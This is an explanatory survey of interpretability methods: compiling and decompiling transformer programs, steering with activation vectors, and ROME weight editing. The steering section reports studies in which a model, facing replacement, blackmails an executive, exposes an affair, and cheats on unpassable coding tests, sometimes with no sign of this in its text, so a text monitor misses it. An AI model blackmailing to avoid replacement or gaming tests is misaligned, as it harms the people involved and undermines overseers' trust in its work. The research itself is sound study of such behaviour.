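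Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021. It is a small programming language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. Most of its variables hold one value for each position in the input. For the input "hello", `tokens` holds the five letters and `indices` holds the numbers 0 to 4. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A program moves information between positions with `select`, which marks the positions each position should read from, and `aggregate`, which averages a variable over the marked positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head.

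Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, describe a compiler for RASP. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the variables take these values:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
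| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

At the last position, `prevs` marks all four positions, and the average of 1, 0, 0 and 1 is 1/2. Tracr turns a program like this into a transformer in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph with one node for each operation.
2. List the values that each variable can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance.
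3. Translate each node into a component. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, which works as a lookup table for categories and as a series of straight-line segments for numbers. A `select` becomes a head's query and key matrices, and the matching `aggregate` becomes its value and output matrices.
4. Assign the components to layers, so that each one comes after those it depends on.
5. Give each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of every other variable.
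6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled example has a residual stream of 14 dimensions, of which twelve hold the input embeddings and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Each layer applies attention before its MLP, so the first layer's attention does nothing and its MLP computes `is_x`. In the second layer, attention averages `is_x` over the tokens so far, and the MLP does nothing.

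A linear probe on this model could tell which tokens are "x" before the first MLP has computed `is_x`, because the token "x" has its own direction in the input embeddings.

Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few because Tracr cannot combine selectors with "and" or "or". A later language and compiler, *ALTA*, adds loops and can express methods for addition and parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s) that work on inputs of any length.

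For the France example, a researcher could also compile both "look up, then move" and "move, then look up" and check whether causal tracing can distinguish them. Lindner and colleagues suggest causal tracing among the methods to test on compiled models, but their own examples are tasks such as counting and sorting.

### Making the weights more realistic

Compiled weights differ greatly from trained ones. Most are zero, no variables share a direction, and the model has only one task. A crude method that selected every component with nonzero weights would do well on such a model despite being useless on a trained one. Lindner and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and put less important ones in superposition. But, as Gupta and colleagues point out, components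 whose weights were all zero before compression are still all zero afterwards.

For InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to have the same internal structure as compiled ones. They matched each head and MLP in the compiled model, $M$, to one in the same layer of a larger network, $N$. This left some of the new network's heads without a counterpart. They then trained $N$ with three losses, using random pairs of a base input $b$ and a source input $s$:

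$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{swap}} = \ell\big(M_{V \leftarrow s}(b),\; N_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$
$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \ell\big(y_b,\; N_{U \leftarrow s}(b)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} = \ell\big(y_b,\; N(b)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures the difference between two outputs, $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$, and $V \leftarrow s$ means that component $V$ takes the value it has on the source input. The first loss is an interchange intervention used for training. It gives a component $V$ of the compiled model and its counterpart $\Pi(V)$ in the new network their values from the source input, and penalises any difference between the two models' outputs. The second does the same to a component $U$ that has no counterpart, and penalises any change to the answer. The third penalises wrong answers when there is no intervention.

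Earlier work had used the first and third losses without the second, which lets components outside the stated circuit affect the output. Suppose a network has to compute $3x + 2$ and outputs the sum of three nodes. The first node computes $3x + 2$ and is the only one with a counterpart. The second adds $x$ and the third subtracts $x$. The network is always right, and swapping the first node always gives the expected result, because the other two cancel out. But swapping only the second node changes the answer, so that node affects the output even though the stated circuit leaves it out. The second loss penalises this. Gupta and colleagues call the full method strict interchange intervention training.

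The strict version worked much better in tests. In the 16 main models, swapping a component outside the circuit usually didn't change the answer on any input, and in the worst case it changed the answer on 9% of inputs. Models trained without the second loss often had components outside the circuit with large effects. The strict models' weight distributions were also much closer to those of ordinary trained models than Tracr's were.

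The known circuits are correct only under some interventions. The second loss allows a component outside the circuit to add a constant, and setting that component to zero removes the constant. In one model, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed the answer on a median of 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Miller and colleagues similarly found that the correct circuit in tiny transformers depended on the type of ablation.

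InterpBench now has 86 models. One performs a simplified version of the John and Mary task, and the other 85 come from RASP programs. Of those programs, 59 are from *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024), a collection of 121 programs with their compiled transformers, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. Writing RASP by hand is slow, so Thurnherr and Scheurer tried using language models. GPT-4 Turbo had five attempts at each of 101 programs and got 57 (56%) right, compared with 96% when it wrote the same algorithms in Python. To count as correct, a program had to compile, pass Tracr's checks and give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, both as a program and as a transformer. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs themselves.

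They kept Tracr's unrealistic weights and argue that such models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. A method that can interpret trained transformers should also interpret these simpler ones, so failing the test counts against a method, but passing it proves little. This argument seems mostly right, but a method could also fail because it relies on something that ordinary models have and the test models lack. InterpBench may contain an example.

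More recent work combines the two steps. For instance, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compiles RASP programs with Tracr, then translates the compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained models.

### How circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on their 16 main models: ACDC, which tests edges one at a time; attribution patching, with and without integrated gradients; and two versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn a mask over the model's components or edges. The researchers varied the setting that controls the size of each method's circuits and measured how well the method separated the true circuit's edges from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

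ACDC did significantly better than every method except attribution patching with integrated gradients. Against the component version of subnetwork probing, the p-value was about 0.0004 and the effect size was 0.74, so a randomly chosen ACDC score beats a randomly chosen score of the other method about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues had earlier found little difference between these two methods on a few tasks, which included some compiled models.

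Gupta and colleagues conclude that attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC on these tasks. This is slightly too strong, since a test on 16 models could easily miss a modest difference. On one model, ACDC did worse than every method except plain attribution patching.

Plain attribution patching did badly on the benchmark, although Syed and colleagues had found that it matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Those hand-made circuits may have been wrong, but the benchmark could also be at fault. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the right result. Plain attribution patching relies on those gradients, so it gets little information from such a model, though the version with integrated gradients didn't seem to be affected. The low score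 may therefore reflect how the benchmark's models were trained more than how plain attribution patching performs on ordinary ones.

### Compiling one part and training the rest

A compiler like Tracr needs the whole algorithm in advance, which nobody can write out for a language model. Compiled models are therefore limited to tasks that a person can fully specify.

The programming language Cajal relaxes this requirement by allowing free variables, which a program uses without defining, like $x$ in $x + 1$. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) introduced the language and proved that its programs compile correctly into neurons that compute linear functions. *Compiling to transformers*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), extended it to transformers. The experimenters took a program that conditionally reverses a sequence, compiled it into an attention head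 and trained the transformer by gradient descent. They report that transformers can learn to use a compiled program that specifies only part of their behaviour.

This gives researchers one known mechanism to test against in a model whose other weights are learned. They can check whether a method finds the compiled head and describes it correctly, but they have no such check for the learned parts. They would also need to confirm that the trained model depends on the compiled head for the inputs they test, because training could produce another mechanism that gives the same answer.

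### Recovering a program from a trained transformer

Recovering a program from a trained network is harder than compiling one into a transformer, because training may not produce anything that resembles a program. One conjecture gives some theoretical reason to expect programs in certain cases. It predicts that if a short RASP program can solve a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. But a model could do this without using that program.

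In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such programs in small transformers. They first rewrote the whole network as a very long program, then removed as much of it as they could. The programs are in D-RASP, a version of RASP whose `aggregate` uses the same softmax weighting as real attention.

The rewriting works by keeping separate what the residual stream adds together. At the start, the stream at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ identify the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ hold the embeddings. A head's attention score for positions $i$ and $j$ then splits into four terms:

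$$t_i^{\top} E^{\top} Q^{\top} K E\, t_j + t_i^{\top} E^{\top} Q^{\top} K P\, p_j + p_i^{\top} P^{\top} Q^{\top} K E\, t_j + p_i^{\top} P^{\top} Q^{\top} K P\, p_j$$

where $Q$ and $K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Each term becomes one `select` in the program. The matrix between the two vectors has a row and a column for every token or position, so a person can read it directly. For example, if the large entries of the last matrix all lie one step off the diagonal, the head attends to the previous position.

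The same expansion continues through later layers, with a separate variable for each path that information can take. Huang and colleagues prove that the resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the network if each normalisation step can use a fixed scaling factor instead of one that varies with the input. The rewriting works for any transformer of this type that meets this condition, so the proof doesn't show that the network has a simple algorithm. The program also grows rapidly with depth, from 56 lines for a one-layer model with four heads to 16,201,616 for a four-layer model with four heads per layer.

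Pruning therefore shows whether a short program exists. The researchers attach a gate to each connection and train the gates to close as many connections as possible while keeping the output distribution close to the original. When a gate closes, a learned constant replaces whatever the connection carried. They prune whole components first, then paths and finally the separate terms of the attention scores, so they never have to write out the full program. Where they can, they replace the remaining matrices and MLPs with simple operations from a library, such as "attend to the previous position". A decompilation counts as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program and the network make the same prediction at every scored position.

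They trained GPT-2-style models with one to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets). The training inputs had up to 50 tokens and the test inputs up to 150. For each task, the table counts the model that handled longer inputs best:

| Tasks | Handled longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not handle longer inputs | Of these, decompiled |
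|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Some of the programs are very short. The one-layer and four-layer models above, trained to find the most frequent letter in a string, both reduced to the same three-line program. A head attends equally to every token, which gives the share of each letter, and the model then predicts the letter with the largest share. Tracr's example uses nearly the same calculation, but here the network learned it.

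To copy a string without repeated tokens, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a later head finds the token that followed the current token's earlier appearance. Interpretability researchers had already found this pattern in language models.

In the program for strings of "a" and "b" that nest like brackets, up to four deep, attention computes averages, so it can give the share of each letter but not the count. The start-of-text marker appears exactly once, so the model can compare the letters' shares with the marker's share. It allows another "a" only when the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the marker.

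A model can learn a different sorting program from the one a person would write. Tracr's program counts how many numbers are no larger than each one and uses the count to move that number to its place. The trained model outputs one number at a time, and at each step it attends mostly to the smallest number larger than the current one. The comparison is not quite direct because the two models produce their output differently, but a researcher who looked for Tracr's algorithm in the trained model would have been looking for the wrong algorithm.

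### Where no program emerged

None of the models that failed on longer inputs could be decompiled. The three algorithmic tasks were binary addition, parity, and copying strings with many repetitions. Bakalova (2026), one of the paper's two lead authors, writes in a summary that such models "cannot be decompiled". This could be partly because the program had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those where the network made mistakes. Huang and colleagues checked this with six models that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on the longest ones. Three of the six could be decompiled when the program only had to match the network up to 50 tokens. The other three still could not, so their correct answers on short inputs seem to come from something more complicated.

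A failure to decompile a model is also weak evidence about whether its task has a simple program. The method worked for bracket-like strings with a maximum depth of two, four and twelve, but not three. It also worked for strings of "a" whose length is a multiple of two, but not of four. In all five cases where decompilation failed on a model that handled longer inputs, it failed because the model needed normalisation in its original, nonlinear form. Other models trained on the same tasks might not need it.

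A successful decompilation is closer to an account of the mechanism than an ordinary circuit is. It specifies what each step computes and applies to inputs of any length up to the limit, whereas a circuit usually covers only one sentence template. But the evidence still shows only that the program is sufficient. If the network has a backup route, pruning may remove it. The method also trains the replacement constants and scaling factors to reproduce the original output, and sometimes refits the MLPs, which could make up for steps that pruning removed. Interchange interventions on both the program and the original network would be a stronger test.

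### From small models to large language models

So far, researchers have recovered whole programs from transformers of up to four layers, each trained on a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short program could describe a whole language model, because the training data covers so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They think it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks, as the copying pattern suggests, but they haven't tested this. Their method also assumes GPT-2's way of encoding positions, which most newer models don't use. Normalisation may be less of a problem. In work they cite, language models lost little performance after being fine-tuned to run without its nonlinear part, though researchers would then be studying the fine-tuned model, not the original.

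InterpBench has a similar limit. Its models are so small and have so few features that Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders. We therefore can't use a circuit-finding method's accuracy on these models to predict its accuracy on a model that uses the same components for thousands of tasks.

*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) applies a more modest method to full-size language models. The researchers collect examples of where an attention head attends, use another language model to write Python programs that predict this from the text, and keep the program that fits best. They report that these programs reproduce a substantial fraction of attention patterns and can replace learned heads without much change in the model's behaviour. The programs describe where a head attends, but not what information it moves or what the MLPs do with it.

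A short program could describe how a model moves "France" to the end of the prompt, but the hardest part of factual recall is the step from countries to capitals, which needs a table with an entry for every country. Neither the compilers nor the decompilers have yet shown how a trained language model stores that table.

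## Steering behaviour by adding vectors to activations

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations while it generates text, leaving the weights unchanged. The vector is meant to represent a trait or topic, such as flattery or refusal. A researcher can steer a model without knowing what program, if any, the model runs.

A popular way to make a steering vector is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) described in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. It averages the difference in activations over hundreds of pairs of prompts, which cancels much of what is peculiar to any one prompt. An earlier method used a single pair and worked for some behaviours but not others.

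### From paired prompts to a vector

1. Write pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same question with two answer options, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the trait and the other with the letter of its opposite. The trait's answer should be "A" in some questions and "B" in others, or the vector may simply encode the letter.
2. Run the model on both prompts and save the residual stream at the answer letter, at some layer $\ell$. Call these activations $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$.
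3. Average the differences over all $N$ pairs:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^+ - h_i^-\big)$$

4. Choose the layer by trying each one on questions that played no part in making the vector. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the best was layer 13.
5. During generation, add a multiple of the vector at that layer, at every position after the user's prompt:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v$$

A positive coefficient $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait, and a negative one should weaken it.

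As an illustration, suppose activations have only two numbers, the first for agreeing with the user and the second for warmth. Two invented questions give these activations:

| Question | Sycophantic answer | Other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3) | (1, 1) | (5, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 6) | (0, 2) | (3, 4) |

The steering vector is the average difference, (4, 3), which has length 5. If a new prompt produces the activation (0, 1), adding the vector once gives (4, 4), close to the sycophantic average of (4.5, 4.5). Adding it three times gives (12, 10), far beyond anything in the data.

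Real vectors can have striking effects. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 7B Chat called it a great idea with a sycophancy vector added, and declined to recommend it with the vector subtracted. Panickssery and colleagues also measured the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version gave to the trait's answer on 50 new questions per trait:

| Trait | $\alpha = -1$ | No steering | $\alpha = 1$ |
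|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Adding the sycophancy vector lowered the sycophancy score by 0.03 on 50 questions. That drop could be noise, but the vector clearly didn't raise sycophancy as the other vectors raised their traits. Steering also added to the effect of instructions. A system prompt that asked the model to accept changes raised its score for accepting changes to 0.79, and combining the prompt with the vector for that trait raised it to 0.93.

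The coefficient sets how far the activation moves, but the strength of the resulting trait also depends on where the activation started. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method does not account for how much of the behaviour is already present. In the invented example, adding the vector takes (0, 1) to (4, 4), but if another prompt had already produced (4, 4), it would take the activation to (8, 7). Clamping avoids this by setting the activation's position along the vector to a chosen value, whatever it was before.

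Linear probes and sparse autoencoders, both described earlier, can also supply steering vectors. A researcher can use the direction that a probe reads, or the direction that an autoencoder feature adds to the reconstructed activation. With an autoencoder, the researcher doesn't have to write paired prompts, but still has to find a feature that matches the trait.

Vectors for character traits are often called persona vectors, and researchers can use them for monitoring as well as steering. To monitor a trait, they compute the length of the activation's projection onto the vector, $h \cdot v / \lVert v \rVert$. This length is 0.6 for the activation (0, 1) and 5.6 for (4, 4), so a rise during a conversation would suggest growing sycophancy. Such a reading supports only a presence claim until someone shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour.

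### Emotion vectors and a model's conduct

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of measurement in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about characters who felt that emotion, without naming it or using a direct synonym. They then averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions that varied most in neutral dialogues, because things unrelated to emotion had affected some of the readings. They stress that the resulting vectors are not evidence either way about whether the model feels anything.

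One experiment tested whether emotion vectors that correlate with a model's preferences can also change them. The researchers asked the model to choose between activities, using every ordered pair from a list of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities that produced high readings for "blissful" tended to score well, and those that produced high readings for "hostile" tended to score badly. The researchers then added one vector at a time to the activations at the tokens of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a vector's readings and the original scores predicted how far, and in which direction, adding the vector moved the scores (r = 0.85). However, the added vectors were half as long as a typical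 activation, which is a very large change.

A test of blackmail used much smaller ones. The model plays Alex, an email assistant at a company, and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The final version of Sonnet 4.5 recognised this scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone, so the researchers used an earlier snapshot. They added vectors with 5% of the length of a typical activation:

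| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering in one direction raised the rate to 72%, and steering in the other cut it to zero. Disruption to the model alone could have lowered the rate, but it would be unlikely to produce both results. Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Steering away from "nervous" raised the rate, and the model expressed fewer moral reservations in its reasoning. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" lowered the rate, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is pleasant.

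The results for "angry" show why it is useful to try several strengths. Blackmail was most frequent when the added vector was about 2.5% as long as a typical activation, and declined at higher strengths. At 10%, the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage, and strong steering away from "calm" often had the same effect. The lower blackmail rate in these runs did not mean that the model behaved better.

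The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. Steering raised the rate of cheating on the tests from about 5% when it was strongly away from "desperate" to about 70% when it was strongly towards it. In one transcript, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a monitor that reads only the text could miss the state that made cheating more likely.

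In tests of sycophancy, steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user claimed to paint disasters before they happened and was now afraid to paint them. Without steering, the model politely suggested coincidence. When steered towards "loving", it called the paintings a gift. When steered away from "calm", it swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. Measuring only agreement with the delusion would have missed this harshness.

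### Inputs that move the wrong way

These results are all averages over many runs, which can hide the inputs on which steering fails. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on each input separately. They made vectors for 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and behaviour, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

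For each question, they varied the coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the trait's answer minus the logit of the other answer. They defined steerability as the slope of the best-fitting straight line through these points. If the difference in logits rises from −1 to 3 as the coefficient goes from −1 to 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait.

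Every dataset contained some inputs with negative slopes, and in several datasets nearly half the slopes were negative. If half the inputs had a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average would be 1 and the vector would seem to work.

Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. On some datasets, steering worked better when the answer showing the trait was "A", and on others when it was "B", although the researchers had balanced the letters when they made the vectors. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", it also mattered which one showed the trait. Balancing removes the letter from the average difference, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards both letters.

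Some traits could hardly be steered, and both models tended to be easy or hard to steer on the same datasets. Vectors generally still worked when Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, though less well on average. They worked better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the instructions. This is a problem for using steering to produce behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

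### Predicting which vectors will work

If reliability depends on the dataset, researchers may be able to use the activations that produce a vector to predict whether it will work. Braun (2025) tested this in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two sets of activations were well separated along the vector.

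Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) extended the analysis to 38 datasets and six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the averages of the two sets. The denominator is the total variance within the two sets, summed over all coordinates. In the invented example, the squared distance is 25. The sycophantic activations have a total variance of 4.5 and the others 0.5, so the ratio is 25/5 = 5. If the sycophantic activations were instead (12, −3) and (−3, 12), their average and the steering vector would stay the same, but the ratio would fall to about 0.2.

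The researchers calculated the ratio on half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. The correlation across all six models was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

Vector length could explain some of this correlation. A longer vector has a higher ratio and, unless researchers rescale it, also gives a bigger push for each unit of the coefficient. But length can't explain all of it, because the average cosine similarity between the vector and the individual differences, which ignores the vector's length, predicted steerability nearly as well.

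Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that steering works to the extent that the average difference recovers the true direction of the trait. They tested this on artificial activations with a known direction, and the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the vector matched that direction. In a real model, nobody knows the true direction or whether there is only one. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational and say that a third factor could explain both separation and steerability. They also measured only the logits of multiple-choice answers, so a researcher can't tell from a high ratio whether the steered model will still write well.

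### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested steering on free text in *AxBench*, a benchmark that compares it with simpler ways to control a model. They used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each, and sampled 500 concepts for each layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

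$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}}$$

If any one score is 0, the total is 0, so a method gets no credit for text that mentions the bridge throughout but ignores the instruction. For each concept, the researchers used five instructions to choose the best of 14 coefficients, then measured the score on another five.

They also tested how well each method could detect the concept in a text. On that scale, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the four layers:

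| Method | Detecting the concept (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes were among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. A probe's training rewards any direction that separates texts with the concept from texts without it, but later layers may barely respond to a push along that direction. Similarly, in the addition experiment by Sutter, Yao and colleagues, one direction separated sums with a carry from the rest, but a different one changed the answer. Detecting a concept along a direction therefore doesn't even show that pushing along it will change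 the model's behaviour.

Prompting's lead was much larger on the 9-billion-parameter model. But AxBench suits prompting, since a request to mention a bridge is easy to put into words, and traits such as sycophancy may be a fairer test of steering. The benchmark's concepts also came from automatic labels for sparse-autoencoder features, and these labels often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. Wu and colleagues say poor labels account for at least part of the autoencoders' low scores. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders "can outperform simple baselines". It uses AxBench's ratings on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, with labelled text from Stack Exchange forums.

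The comparison is discouraging for someone who only wants to control a model. It matters less to a researcher who wants evidence about the model's internals, because a steering vector makes one known change at one place, whereas a prompt can change almost any activation.

### Why a successful vector doesn't show mediation

The effect of steering on a score $m$ is

$$m\big(x \mid \mathrm{do}(h = h_x + \alpha v)\big) - m(x)$$

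where $h_x$ is the activation that prompt $x$ normally produces. This resembles the indirect effect in activation patching. But patching inserts a value that the model produced on another prompt, whereas $h_x + \alpha v$ may be a value that no prompt would ever produce.

Large coefficients make this worse. Later layers learned to process the activations that occur in training, so their response to something very different reveals little about normal runs. Normalisation, which rescales each activation, adds to the problem. In the invented example, the activations (0, 1) and (2, 0) are perpendicular. Adding the vector ten times turns them into (40, 31) and (42, 30), which point in almost the same direction, so rescaling leaves hardly any difference between the two prompts at that position. Consistent with this, Panickssery and colleagues found that large coefficients degraded the text, and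 in AxBench every increase in the coefficient made the models worse at following instructions.

Even with small coefficients, many different directions can work equally well, so success with one vector doesn't single out its direction. If $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation, a small push changes the score by about $\alpha\, g \cdot v$. Any other vector with the same dot product with $g$ has about the same effect, and in a space of several thousand dimensions, infinitely many such vectors point in very different directions. Some may lie partly along directions that are dormant in normal runs, like those in the subspace illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. Braun made vectors for the same traits from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well.

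A vector can also carry traits that happened to occur together in the data. The invented vector adds three units of warmth for every four of agreement, so if steering with it makes a model more sycophantic, the warmth could be the cause. Stories about desperate characters probably also contain more urgency, danger and rule-breaking than other stories, so the "desperate" vector might promote blackmail through any of these.

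In the blackmail study, versions of the scenario that led to more blackmail also produced higher "desperate" readings, and adding the "desperate" vector increased blackmail. Both results support the claim that the scenarios led to blackmail through that direction, but they don't establish it. The difference in readings between scenarios might be far smaller than the added vector, or the scenarios might affect blackmail mainly by another route. The sizes are hard to compare because Sofroniew and colleagues report the readings in standard deviations and the added vectors as a share of a typical activation's length.

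A closer test would measure the activation along the vector in a scenario where the model often blackmails, set it to the same value in a scenario where the model rarely does, and see how much of the difference in behaviour this reproduces. This amounts to activation patching along one direction.

### Checks that narrow the gap

Researchers can compare a steering vector with random vectors of equal length to test whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. One control for the invented vector (4, 3) is (−3, 4), which has the same length and is perpendicular to it. Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used random and perpendicular vectors as controls in *CBMAS*, a study of GPT-2 small. They added a vector for reassuring answers at layer 3 and measured the effect at layer 6. The preference for the reassuring option rose steadily with the coefficient but stayed flat when they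 added the control vectors instead.

That result could also occur if the vector encodes the letter "A" rather than reassurance. In the prompts that Ismail and colleagues describe, the reassuring option is always "A", and they measured the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". Comparison with a random vector would not distinguish these explanations, because a random vector is unlikely to encode either the letter or reassurance. A stricter control would be a vector for an unrelated trait, made from prompts in the same format. If that vector also moved the model towards "A", the format would be the likely cause.

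Measuring behaviour at many coefficients gives a dose-response curve. A steady change around zero is more convincing than a jump at one large value, because small pushes keep activations closer to their normal range. The curve can also reveal reversals, as it did for "angry". It can't show which parts of the model produce the effect. Ismail and colleagues say finding them would require separate interventions on attention heads, MLP features and the paths between them.

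Adding a vector tests whether it can produce a behaviour, but only removing the vector can show whether the behaviour depends on it. Subtracting the vector can go further than removing it. If an activation already has little of the trait, as (0, 1) does, subtracting (4, 3) gives (−4, −2), which is further from the trait than any ordinary answer in the example. The 0% blackmail rate after steering away from "desperate" may reflect this kind of overshoot.

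Projecting the direction out, as in amnesic probing, sets the reading to exactly zero. Even this may be unnatural, because the non-sycophantic answers have readings of 1.4 and 1.2. Setting the reading to their average, 1.3, would be a milder test. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Arditi and colleagues in which removing a single direction suppressed refusal entirely. This result is stronger evidence about how models normally refuse than causing refusal by adding a vector, although the removed direction may also have carried other things.

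Tests for side effects show whether a vector changes more than the intended trait. Panickssery and colleagues gave steered models ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU and found no significant change in performance. A model can pass that test and still write badly or become needlessly harsh, so researchers also need to score free text for fluency, relevance and related traits. They should also read some transcripts, because a model that leaves the executive alone and one that emails the whole company can have the same blackmail rate.

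## Editing weights to change a stored fact

Weight editing changes a model's parameters, so the new behaviour lasts, whereas a steering vector works only while it is being added. The usual goal is to change one stored fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, without affecting anything else the model has learned.

Most current methods build on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper as causal tracing. Their traces pointed to middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. They reasoned that if those MLPs store facts, changing the weights of one should change a fact.

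### How ROME rewrites one entry

An MLP has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, sets how active each neuron is. The second, $W$, turns the list of neuron activations $k$ into the output $Wk$. ROME treats $k$ as a key and $Wk$ as the value stored under it. The key here is the whole list of activations, whereas in the per-neuron formula given earlier, each neuron has its own key.

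To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, ROME takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on about 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", record the neuron activations at the last token, and average them. The averaging makes the key, $k_*$, less dependent on what comes before the name.
2. **Find the new value.** Leave the weights alone and search by gradient descent for an MLP output at that token that makes the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". A second term in the loss penalises any change in what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower. The result is $v_*$.
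3. **Change the matrix** so that the key now retrieves the new value:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ comes from $K$, a large set of keys collected from Wikipedia text. It records how active the neurons usually are, separately and together. Among all the matrices that send $k_*$ to $v_*$, the edited weight matrix changes the values of those other keys the least.

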